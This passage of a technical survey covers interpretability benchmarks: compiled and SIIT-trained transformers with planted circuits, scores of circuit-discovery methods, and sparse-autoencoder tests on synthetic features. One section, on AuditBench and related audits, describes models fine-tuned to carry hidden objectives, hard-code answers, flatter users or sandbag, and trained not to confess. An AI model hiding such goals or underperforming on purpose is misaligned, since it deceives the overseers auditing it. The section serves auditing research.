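The first line gives each position the word before it. At the second "lamp", the next line selects the earlier position that has "lamp" before it, and the last line copies the word at that position, "cloud". The compiler turns the first line into a head in an early layer and the other two into H in a later layer, like the pairs of heads that Olsson and colleagues described. Only H can do the copying, because the compiler gave no other head the weights for it.

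### Why compiled weights look unnatural

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions through every layer, even where nothing uses it, so a researcher can often tell what the network is doing from the residual stream. Trained networks instead pack many features into overlapping directions. Compiled attention is all or nothing, and RASP cannot make a word slightly more likely, as many heads in language models do. Tracr's networks have no LayerNorm, so they cannot show the form of self-repair that comes from the final LayerNorm's rescaling.

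Researchers agree that a method's success on a compiled network is weak evidence that it will work on a trained one, but they disagree somewhat about what failure shows. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues call compiled networks a minimum bar, but add that some methods might fail on them because they rely on features that only trained models have.

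Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and froze all other weights. The training penalised wrong answers and any departure from the original activations at each layer. The network that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A compressed network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its activations and the compiled network's stayed around 0.8. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed network seems to have stored the position as a quantity along one dimension. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network sorted.

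Compiled networks are also scarce, because RASP is hard to write. In 2024, Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write the programs. With 20 examples in the prompt and up to five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. They expected later models to do better. They wrote the remaining programs by hand and published 121 programs with their compiled networks, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters.

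### Training a network to match an algorithm

Instead of writing weights, a researcher can choose an algorithm, assign each of its variables to a component, and train the network until the components play those roles. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, do this with interchange intervention training (IIT), which turns the interchange intervention from a test into a training signal. For a base input b and a source input s, the loss is

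L_IIT = Σ Loss(A(b; v ← v(s)), N(b; h ← h(s)))

A and N are again the outputs of the algorithm and the network. The loss is low when patching component h has the same result as changing its variable v.

Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden values:

h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2, h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.5x2

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The algorithm stores each input in its own variable, and the researchers assigned h1 to the first variable and h2 to the second. If we run the base input (0, 1) and patch in h1 from the source input (1, 0), both of the algorithm's variables are 1, so it answers "true". But the network has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false".

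The network fails on 6 of the 32 possible interventions, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. It reaches the threshold on ordinary inputs only because each hidden value also depends slightly on the other input. One training step on the combination above raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold. The network then passes all 32 interventions and still gives the same answers to ordinary inputs, so measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs alone would not distinguish the two versions.

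Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers train on a sample of pairs and do not expect the loss to reach zero. The result also depends on which component they assign to which variable, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) points out.

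### Keeping the computation out of spare components

IIT patches only the components that the researcher assigned to the algorithm, so its loss does not stop the other components from affecting the answer.

Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 with one component. That component does output 3x + 2, but two spare components output x and −x, which cancel. The network's output is always correct, and patching the assigned component always has the effect expected from the algorithm. But if x is 1 and we patch in the first spare component's output from x = 4, the network's output changes from 5 to 8. An analysis that reported this spare component as important would be right about the network but would be scored as wrong, because the answer key includes only the assigned component.

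To prevent this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, developed strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which has three loss terms:

- The interchange term is L_IIT, which makes the assigned components follow the algorithm.
- The strictness term is Σ Loss(y_b, N(b; u ← u(s))), where u is a spare component and y_b is the right answer for the base input. It penalises the network if patching a spare component changes the answer.
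- The behaviour term is Σ Loss(y_b, N(b)), the ordinary loss on inputs without any patching. It keeps the network from learning to do well only when someone intervenes.

In the example, the strictness term compares 8 with the right answer, 5. Training reduces the difference by making the spare component depend less on x. The spare component can still add a constant to the output, because patching a component whose value is constant doesn't change the output.

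In a test on four tasks, a low weight on the strictness term let spare components affect the answer, while a high weight made the assigned components follow the algorithm less well. The best weight was usually half that of the other two terms.

The first version of SIIT patched one spare component at a time. If two spare heads both carried the fourth word, the network could still use whichever one was not patched. Gupta and colleagues later changed the procedure so that the same run can patch several spare components, each with a probability of one half.

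### Checking InterpBench's circuits

InterpBench is a set of 86 networks trained with SIIT. Gupta and colleagues ran their main evaluation on 16 of them, each trained to match a different compiled program. They trained another on a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and later added 69 more, 59 of them based on programs from TracrBench.

For each of the 16 main networks, they compiled the program with Tracr and built a new transformer with up to four heads per layer, usually more than the compiled transformer had. They assigned each compiled head to a random head in the same layer and left the rest unassigned. In the IOI network, they assigned each step to an entire layer, so its answer key lists layers, not heads.

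They trained the main networks until, on every held-out test, patching an assigned component gave the algorithm's answer and patching a spare one did not change the answer. The 69 later networks scored at least 99.6% on both measures.

Gupta and colleagues then patched every component in the main networks and counted how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 networks, patching any assigned component changed the output every time. Patching a spare component changed the output at most 1% of the time in 14 networks, and at most 4% and 9% of the time in the other two. In networks trained with IIT alone, some spare components had large effects, so the strictness term was needed.

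The answer key still has some faults. One network returns its input, and patching one of its assigned components had no measurable effect. The key counts that component as part of the circuit, but a method based on patching could not find it.

Replacing single components with their means gave results similar to patching, but zeroing them did not. In a network that compares how many opening and closing tokens have appeared, half of the spare components each changed the output at least 75% of the time when zeroed. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

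The circuits did worse when all the spare components were replaced by their means at once. The networks that classify tokens kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The network that computes the fraction of x's had 0% accuracy when an output had to be within 0.05 of the original to count as correct. Its accuracy rose to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

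Gupta and colleagues attribute these losses to the unusual activations that result from ablating many components together, which may be part of the explanation. But if a spare component always gave the same output, replacing that output with its mean would change nothing. The spare components' outputs must therefore still vary, and removing all of that variation at once seems to matter. Patching groups of spare components during training should help, but the published tests of isolated circuits cover only the 16 networks trained without group patching.

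For now, the known circuit is most reliable as ground truth for testing methods that patch one component at a time, and less reliable for methods that use zeroing or judge a circuit by how well it works in isolation.

### Testing whether the networks are realistic

To test whether their networks were realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained other small networks on the same tasks in the ordinary way and made two comparisons. First, for the task of computing the fraction of x's, they measured how much the distribution of weights differed from an ordinary network's. Second, they ran a circuit-discovery method called ACDC at many thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with mean values, and recorded the accuracy at each threshold. They correlated these accuracies with an ordinary network's and averaged the correlations over five tasks.

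| How the network got its weights | Difference in weight distribution (KL divergence) | Correlation with an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are clearly more realistic than compiled ones by both measures. They appear slightly less realistic than IIT networks, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

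These tests don't settle whether the networks are realistic. The distribution of weights doesn't capture how they are arranged, since shuffling a matrix would ruin the network but leave the distribution unchanged. The second comparison depends entirely on ACDC, so it cannot show that the networks are realistic in ways that matter to other methods. Gupta and colleagues found one likely difference when they inspected the SIIT networks, whose gradients were very small. They suspect this is because they trained the networks to perfect scores on both kinds of patching.

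The ordinary networks in these comparisons were also tiny and did only one task each, and results for GPT-2 small suggest that a language model can be very different. In the planted IOI network, patching the assigned components changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time. In GPT-2 small, patching a component of the published IOI circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside the circuit. (The GPT-2 figures leave out the first MLP, whose role the circuit's discoverers did not study.) A method that easily finds the large effects in the planted network could still miss the small ones in GPT-2.

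### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main networks:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose patching makes little difference.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) learns which components it can mask while keeping the network's behaviour.
- Edgewise SP does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
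- EAP with integrated gradients smooths those estimates to make them more accurate.

The researchers varied the setting that determines how many connections each method keeps and calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They published the scores as a plot, with statistical comparisons between the methods. In the table, the effect size is the probability that ACDC scores higher on one randomly chosen network than the other method does on another, counting ties as half.

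| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is better than every method except EAP with integrated gradients, but the evidence that it beats edgewise SP is weak. Five methods make ten possible pairs, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. At that threshold, ACDC is still significantly better than SP and EAP, but not significantly better than edgewise SP. It is safer to treat ACDC, edgewise SP and EAP with integrated gradients as roughly equal on these networks.

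The clear difference between ACDC and SP was new. Conmy and colleagues had earlier found the two about equally good, using mostly circuits that people had worked out by hand. If such a circuit is wrong or incomplete, a correct result can lower a method's score, which makes real differences between methods harder to see.

EAP's low score is harder to interpret because EAP relies on gradients, and SIIT may be why the gradients in these networks are unusually small. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find circuits in these small networks will not find them in large language models. That inference would be fair if EAP had failed because the task was hard, but it may have failed because of how the networks were trained. Other researchers had already reported problems with EAP, so it may well be unreliable in general, but its score here does not establish that.

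### Fine-tuning a hidden behaviour into a language model

All these planted circuits are in small networks. To get a test case in a large language model, researchers usually fine-tune the model to behave in an unusual way and hide it, then see whether auditors can identify the behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tests from 2025. In one by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which made the test repeatable, but they had few models to test on.

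AuditBench has 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, passing off hard-coded answers as solutions to programming problems, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving this way. They then trained all the models to imitate evasive answers so that they would not confess, and for half of them also penalised confessions. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession (14 × 2 × 2).

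To check that the behaviours had been planted, they generated 50 situations that should bring out each behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, even after the training against confessing.

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation with the model, and in 58.0% using the best tool, in which a second language model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue.

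Tools that examine activations helped only on some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and on evasive answers, but made the agent slightly worse on models penalized for confessing. Across all the tools, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, so a benchmark built with one training method could be badly misleading.

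A tool can score low even when it detects something relevant. For example, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in the model that hard-coded answers, but the agent did not work out what they meant. The scores also don't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Estimating false alarms would require including models without a planted behaviour and letting the agent report that it found nothing.

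For work on circuits, the main limitation is that fine-tuning lets researchers choose a model's behavior but not the components that produce it. If someone claims that a particular head makes the model flatter users, AuditBench provides no ground truth for checking the claim. Training only one layer would confine the weight changes to that layer, but later components, whose weights stayed the same, might still contribute much of the computation behind the flattery.

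### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models may also be too easy to audit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

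δ_j = average of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the original)

These averages contained readable information about the training data, even though the texts were unrelated to that data. The researchers added a multiple of the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about baking a cake.

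They then gave this information to an AI agent and let it query the models five times. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only converse with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 queries.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always shifting its predictions towards baking. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ and replaced it with the original model's. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two out of three got better at predicting unrelated text. They also tested other directions, which they computed by subtracting the activations at random pairs of positions, to avoid directions that barely affect the network. Replacing the activations along most of these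 had almost no effect.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces considerably, even with one unrelated text per ten training documents. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. But mixing also weakened the planted facts, especially in a small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A method that does well on narrowly fine-tuned models by comparing them with their originals may therefore do much worse on behaviour that emerged from broad training.

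AuditBench's tools do not include a comparison with the original model, but its models may still contain such traces. The models trained only on documents were easier to audit than those trained on a mixture of conversations, as we would expect if traces helped. But the document-trained models also confessed more readily, which could explain the difference too.

### Checks to run on a planted circuit

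Suppose a researcher has planted a copying head, H, in a network and wants to find out whether various methods can identify it. These checks come first:

1. Compare the network's answers with those of an independently written program. Thurnherr and Scheurer used 1,000 inputs and tested both the RASP program and the compiled transformer, since compilation can introduce errors.
2. Patch H between prompts with different fourth words, and check that the answer changes to the word from the source prompt.
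3. Patch each spare component alone, then random groups of them, then all of them together. Report the largest effect as well as the average, because one spare head that copies is enough to make the answer key wrong.
4. Repeat the third check with means and with zeros. If the results differ, say which kind of ablation the answer key assumes, and do not mark down a method for using another.
5. State how finely the answer key divides the network. A key that assigns copying to a layer cannot show whether a method picked the right head in it.
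6. Rank the components by the size of their outputs and of their gradients, in case either ranking alone identifies H. For a fine-tuned model, compare its activations on unrelated text with those of the original.
7. Train an ordinary network on the same task, and compare the two on whatever the methods rely on. For a method such as EAP, that means gradients.
8. Repeat the second and third checks after any further training or compression, because a network can keep giving the right answers after it has stopped following the planted algorithm.

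## Testing feature-finding methods on data with known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, whereas circuit-discovery methods choose among existing components such as attention heads. Researchers often treat each direction as a feature, meaning something the network represents. They label the direction, for example "the next word is cloud", and strengthen or remove it to change the network's behaviour. But nobody knows which features a language model uses, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives this as one reason there is little evidence that such labels are valid. To test whether SAEs learn the right directions, researchers choose a set of directions, build artificial activations from them, and train SAEs on those activations.

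### The sparse-sum model of activations

Most of these tests assume that an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i

Here f_i is the unit-length direction of feature i, b_i is 1 if the feature is active on this input and 0 if not, and c_i is its strength. The sum is sparse because only a few features are active at once. There can be many more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and the directions then have to overlap.

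The SAE receives only x. Its encoder computes a number z_j for each learned direction d_j, and most of these numbers are zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions, along with a constant that I leave out here:

x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j

A latent is a direction paired with its number, and L0 is the average count of latents active on an input. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping L0 low. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

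Perfect reconstruction does not show that the learned directions are the true ones. Suppose two dimensions of the residual stream carry two features. The first, f1 = (1, 0), has strength 3 and indicates that a list is repeating. The second, f2 = (0, 1), has strength 4 and indicates that the next word is "cloud". The feature f2 is active only when a list is repeating. An SAE learns d1 = (1, 0), which is correct, and d2 = (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the two features.

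| Repeating prompt | Activation | True features | SAE's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word is not "cloud" | (3, 0) | 3 f1 | 3 d1 |
| Next word is "cloud" | (3, 4) | 3 f1 + 4 f2 | 5 d2 |

The reconstruction is exact in both cases, and on the "cloud" prompts it uses one latent where the true description needs two, so training for sparsity favours the wrong dictionary. The latent for repetition is inactive on those prompts even though the list still repeats, a problem called feature absorption. Using d2 to make "cloud" more likely would also strengthen the signal for repetition.

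Large dictionaries make good reconstruction even easier. In two dimensions, every possible activation is within 3 degrees of one of 64 evenly spaced directions, so a single latent could account for more than 99.7% of the activation's squared length, whatever the true features were. Directions cover a space with hundreds of dimensions much less densely, but an SAE can combine dozens of latents to reconstruct each activation.

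### Planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test in which the known features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In one setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, because features in real models also seem to vary widely in frequency. Both settings averaged 20 active features per input. The researchers gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the number of features and the average number active per input.

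They compared four types of SAE:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch.
- JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the input alone.

When the planted features occurred equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

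TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the test was fair to the other three methods. The researchers think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is somewhat surprising because the true number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can adapt to this variation while TopK cannot.

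When feature frequencies varied, all four SAE types had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. These percentages count every feature equally, but we calculate from the frequency distribution that the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore describe much of what is active on a typical input while missing most of the features.

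That is a serious limitation for finding rare features, such as one for a particular word. Plotting recovery against frequency would show how common a feature has to be before an SAE is likely to find it.

### Random baselines on real models

The same researchers trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where the true features are unknown. They compared normal SAEs with three versions that could learn less. One had fixed random decoder directions. Another could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder.

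The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of predicting a concept from the single best latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
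|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers also had one language model describe what activated a latent and another use the description to predict when the latent would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one with directions near their random starting values. The researchers conclude that high scores on these metrics do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* supports a similar conclusion.

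The paper also says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. No single baseline comes close on every metric. Across models, layers and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence of no difference.

The best baseline is also not fully random, because its directions can move during training. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that feature. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, the editing score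 fell only to 0.681, but that limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. Completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did much worse at editing.

TopK SAEs showed the same pattern on Gemma, and the researchers infer that TopK succeeded on planted features only because the setup was simple. This does not follow, because if the metrics cannot detect whether an SAE has learned real features, a TopK SAE could have learned some and still not stood out on them.

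One possible defence of SAEs is that groups of latents represent a concept together, even if no single latent does. The researchers reply that people label and steer latents individually. They also tested probes that use five latents, and the best baseline scored only 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained SAE. But the trained SAE's lead was larger with five latents than with one in five of the six comparisons, which slightly favours the defence.

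### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Features in these synthetic data were independent, unlike the two in the "cloud" example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where some features tend to occur together and others depend on a more general feature. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The benchmark generates each activation in four steps:

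1. Draw a random number for each feature, with correlations between features, and activate the feature if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds determine how common each feature is.
2. Draw a strength for every active feature.
3. Switch off any feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random, then scale its strength with the parent's.
4. Add up the active directions, weighted by strength, and add a constant.

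On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

They measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages their absolute cosines:

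MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |d_j · f_i|

L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, and the sum is over the matched pairs.

The second score, F1, measures whether latents are active on the right inputs. It compares each latent with the feature whose direction is closest. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is active too, and recall is the share of the feature's activations on which the latent is active. For each latent,

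F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark reports the average over latents. Several latents can have the same closest feature, so it also reports how many different features the latents cover.

In the "cloud" example, the MCC is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If 20 of 100 repeating prompts lead to "cloud", the latent for repetition has perfect precision but a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 0.89. The other latent has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 is about 0.94. Both scores detect an error that explained variance misses. An MCC well above zero is not necessarily impressive, because a random direction in this benchmark has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its closest feature.

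### What SynthSAEBench reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at different values of L0, with five seeds each. The results resembled earlier findings on language models in several ways:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but reconstructed activations poorly.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.
- A higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision.
- SAE latents detected features less accurately than supervised probes did.

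The best SAEs had an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and the experimenters also tuned a threshold for each one. The SAEs learned without labels, and their latents counted as active whenever they were above zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor thresholds rather than wrong directions.

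Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance in the benchmark but low MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, each time picking the latent that best fits the unexplained part of the activation and then subtracting its contribution.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features. Its step-by-step search can find a combination of latents that fits an activation even if those latents don't correspond to the features that produced it.

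The ranking of SAE types is less certain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four types on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka had the lowest recovery scores, at 0.309 and 0.375 for two values of L0. BatchTopK scored 0.322 and 0.489, and TopK scored 0.644 and 0.825. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK. The two teams used different recovery scores and training procedures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that are almost never active. A result that seems to come from the type of SAE may therefore depend on how the researchers trained it.

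An SAE may also recover features poorly because it is too small. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE can sometimes reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem that better SAEs should solve. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes experiments with 16,384 latents, one per feature, which can help separate the effect of size from other causes.

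Other researchers check whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same dictionary, as in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This check also works on real models, because it does not require knowing the true features. But agreement between seeds does not show that a dictionary is correct. In the "cloud" example, SAEs trained from every seed could learn the same mixture, because it is sparser than the true features.

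### Using planted features to test the metrics

Planted features can also show whether a metric used on real models tracks the truth. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six metrics from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. Three of them have versions that work on synthetic data:

- **Sparse probing** measures how accurately a probe can detect a concept from a few latents.
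- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents that matter most for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this damages a probe for that class than probes for other classes.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

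Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five types of SAE at seven values of L0, and calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC. A good metric should correlate strongly with the MCC for the 4,096 most frequent features, which an SAE with 4,096 latents should roughly cover. The rarer features served as a negative control, so their correlation should be near zero.

| Metric and features tested | Few latents | More | Most |
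|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, frequent | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, rare | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, frequent | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, frequent | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

(The columns are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.)

Sparse probing passed the test. TPP did not correlate with the MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents, and it tracked the MCC better on rare features than on frequent ones. SCR seemed to work at 10 latents, but at 500 it gave lower scores to better SAEs. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations of the frequent features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at 10 latents.

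L0 may confound the result for sparse probing. The MCC tends to rise or stay level as L0 increases, and a probe may do better when more latents are active, so a higher L0 could raise both scores. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would remove this confounding but leave only five SAEs at each level. Sparse probing scores are also too close to the maximum to distinguish good SAEs well. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every trained SAE were more than 99% accurate on single frequent features, although these SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

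Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma SAE, so that each latent was active on the same inputs but pointed in the wrong direction. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for automatic descriptions stayed at 0.790, because neither metric uses the decoder. The editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A high probing score therefore gives no direct evidence that adding a latent's direction to the model will have the intended effect.

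This helps reconcile the audit with the random baselines. Sparse probing can rank trained SAEs fairly well and still give a high score to an SAE with random directions.

TPP and SCR also did badly on real models. With 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric. The most reliable metric in the audit was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, although it was also poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. The editing metric and automatic descriptions remain untested against planted features, because the first needs a real language model and the second needs real text.

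Chanin repeated the synthetic tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and SCR's correlation with the MCC at its standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He considers this variation too large to be sampling noise in the tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are very imprecise. With five cases, the rank correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.5. The perfect SAE's low rank is better evidence against SCR.

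### What if real activations are not sparse sums?

All these tests assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Real networks may represent some concepts differently. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week around a circle, so that no single direction represents "Tuesday". An SAE could then recover every planted feature in a synthetic test and still describe the real model badly.

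Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a best case. When an SAE fails on a real model, people often blame the sparse-sum assumption, which may be false. In SynthSAEBench the assumption is true by construction, yet no SAE recovers the features perfectly, so the two conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar argument about independence, saying that realistic correlations would only make its test harder.

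The reply supports the claim that current SAEs have problems of their own. It does not show that a method which fails on synthetic data must also fail on a real model, because the synthetic data could be harder in other ways, such as having more overlap between feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SynthSAEBench has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma has far fewer features, its directions may be easier to separate. The test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions has even more overlap. By the formula in *SynthSAEBench*, the average absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.37 in that test, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

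Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that their benchmark reproduces behaviours already known from language models, and they take this as evidence that its results transfer to those models. This is some evidence, but a new prediction that later held on real models would be stronger. Data with a different structure might also produce the same behaviours, so reproducing them does not establish that real activations are sparse sums.

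They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. They suggest building synthetic datasets on rival assumptions, such as that features occupy curved surfaces, and comparing SAEs' behaviour on each with their behaviour on language models. If only one kind of dataset reproduced the behaviour seen on language models, that would be evidence about how the models represent features as well as about the SAEs.

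## Scoring recovery and testing whether planted confounds are detected

Researchers know the connections in a circuit they planted, so they can score an analysis on whether it finds them. When they don't know the true connections, they usually fall back on faithfulness, which scores only the circuit's output.

### Counting right and wrong edges

Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, and a researcher has planted a circuit that uses 50 of them. An analysis returns 80 edges, and 40 of those belong to the circuit.

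| | Planted | Not planted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not returned | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three rates describe this result:

- **Recall** is the share of planted edges that the analysis returned: 40/50 = 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of returned edges that are planted: 40/80 = 50%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of the other edges that the analysis wrongly returned: 40/950 = 4.2%.

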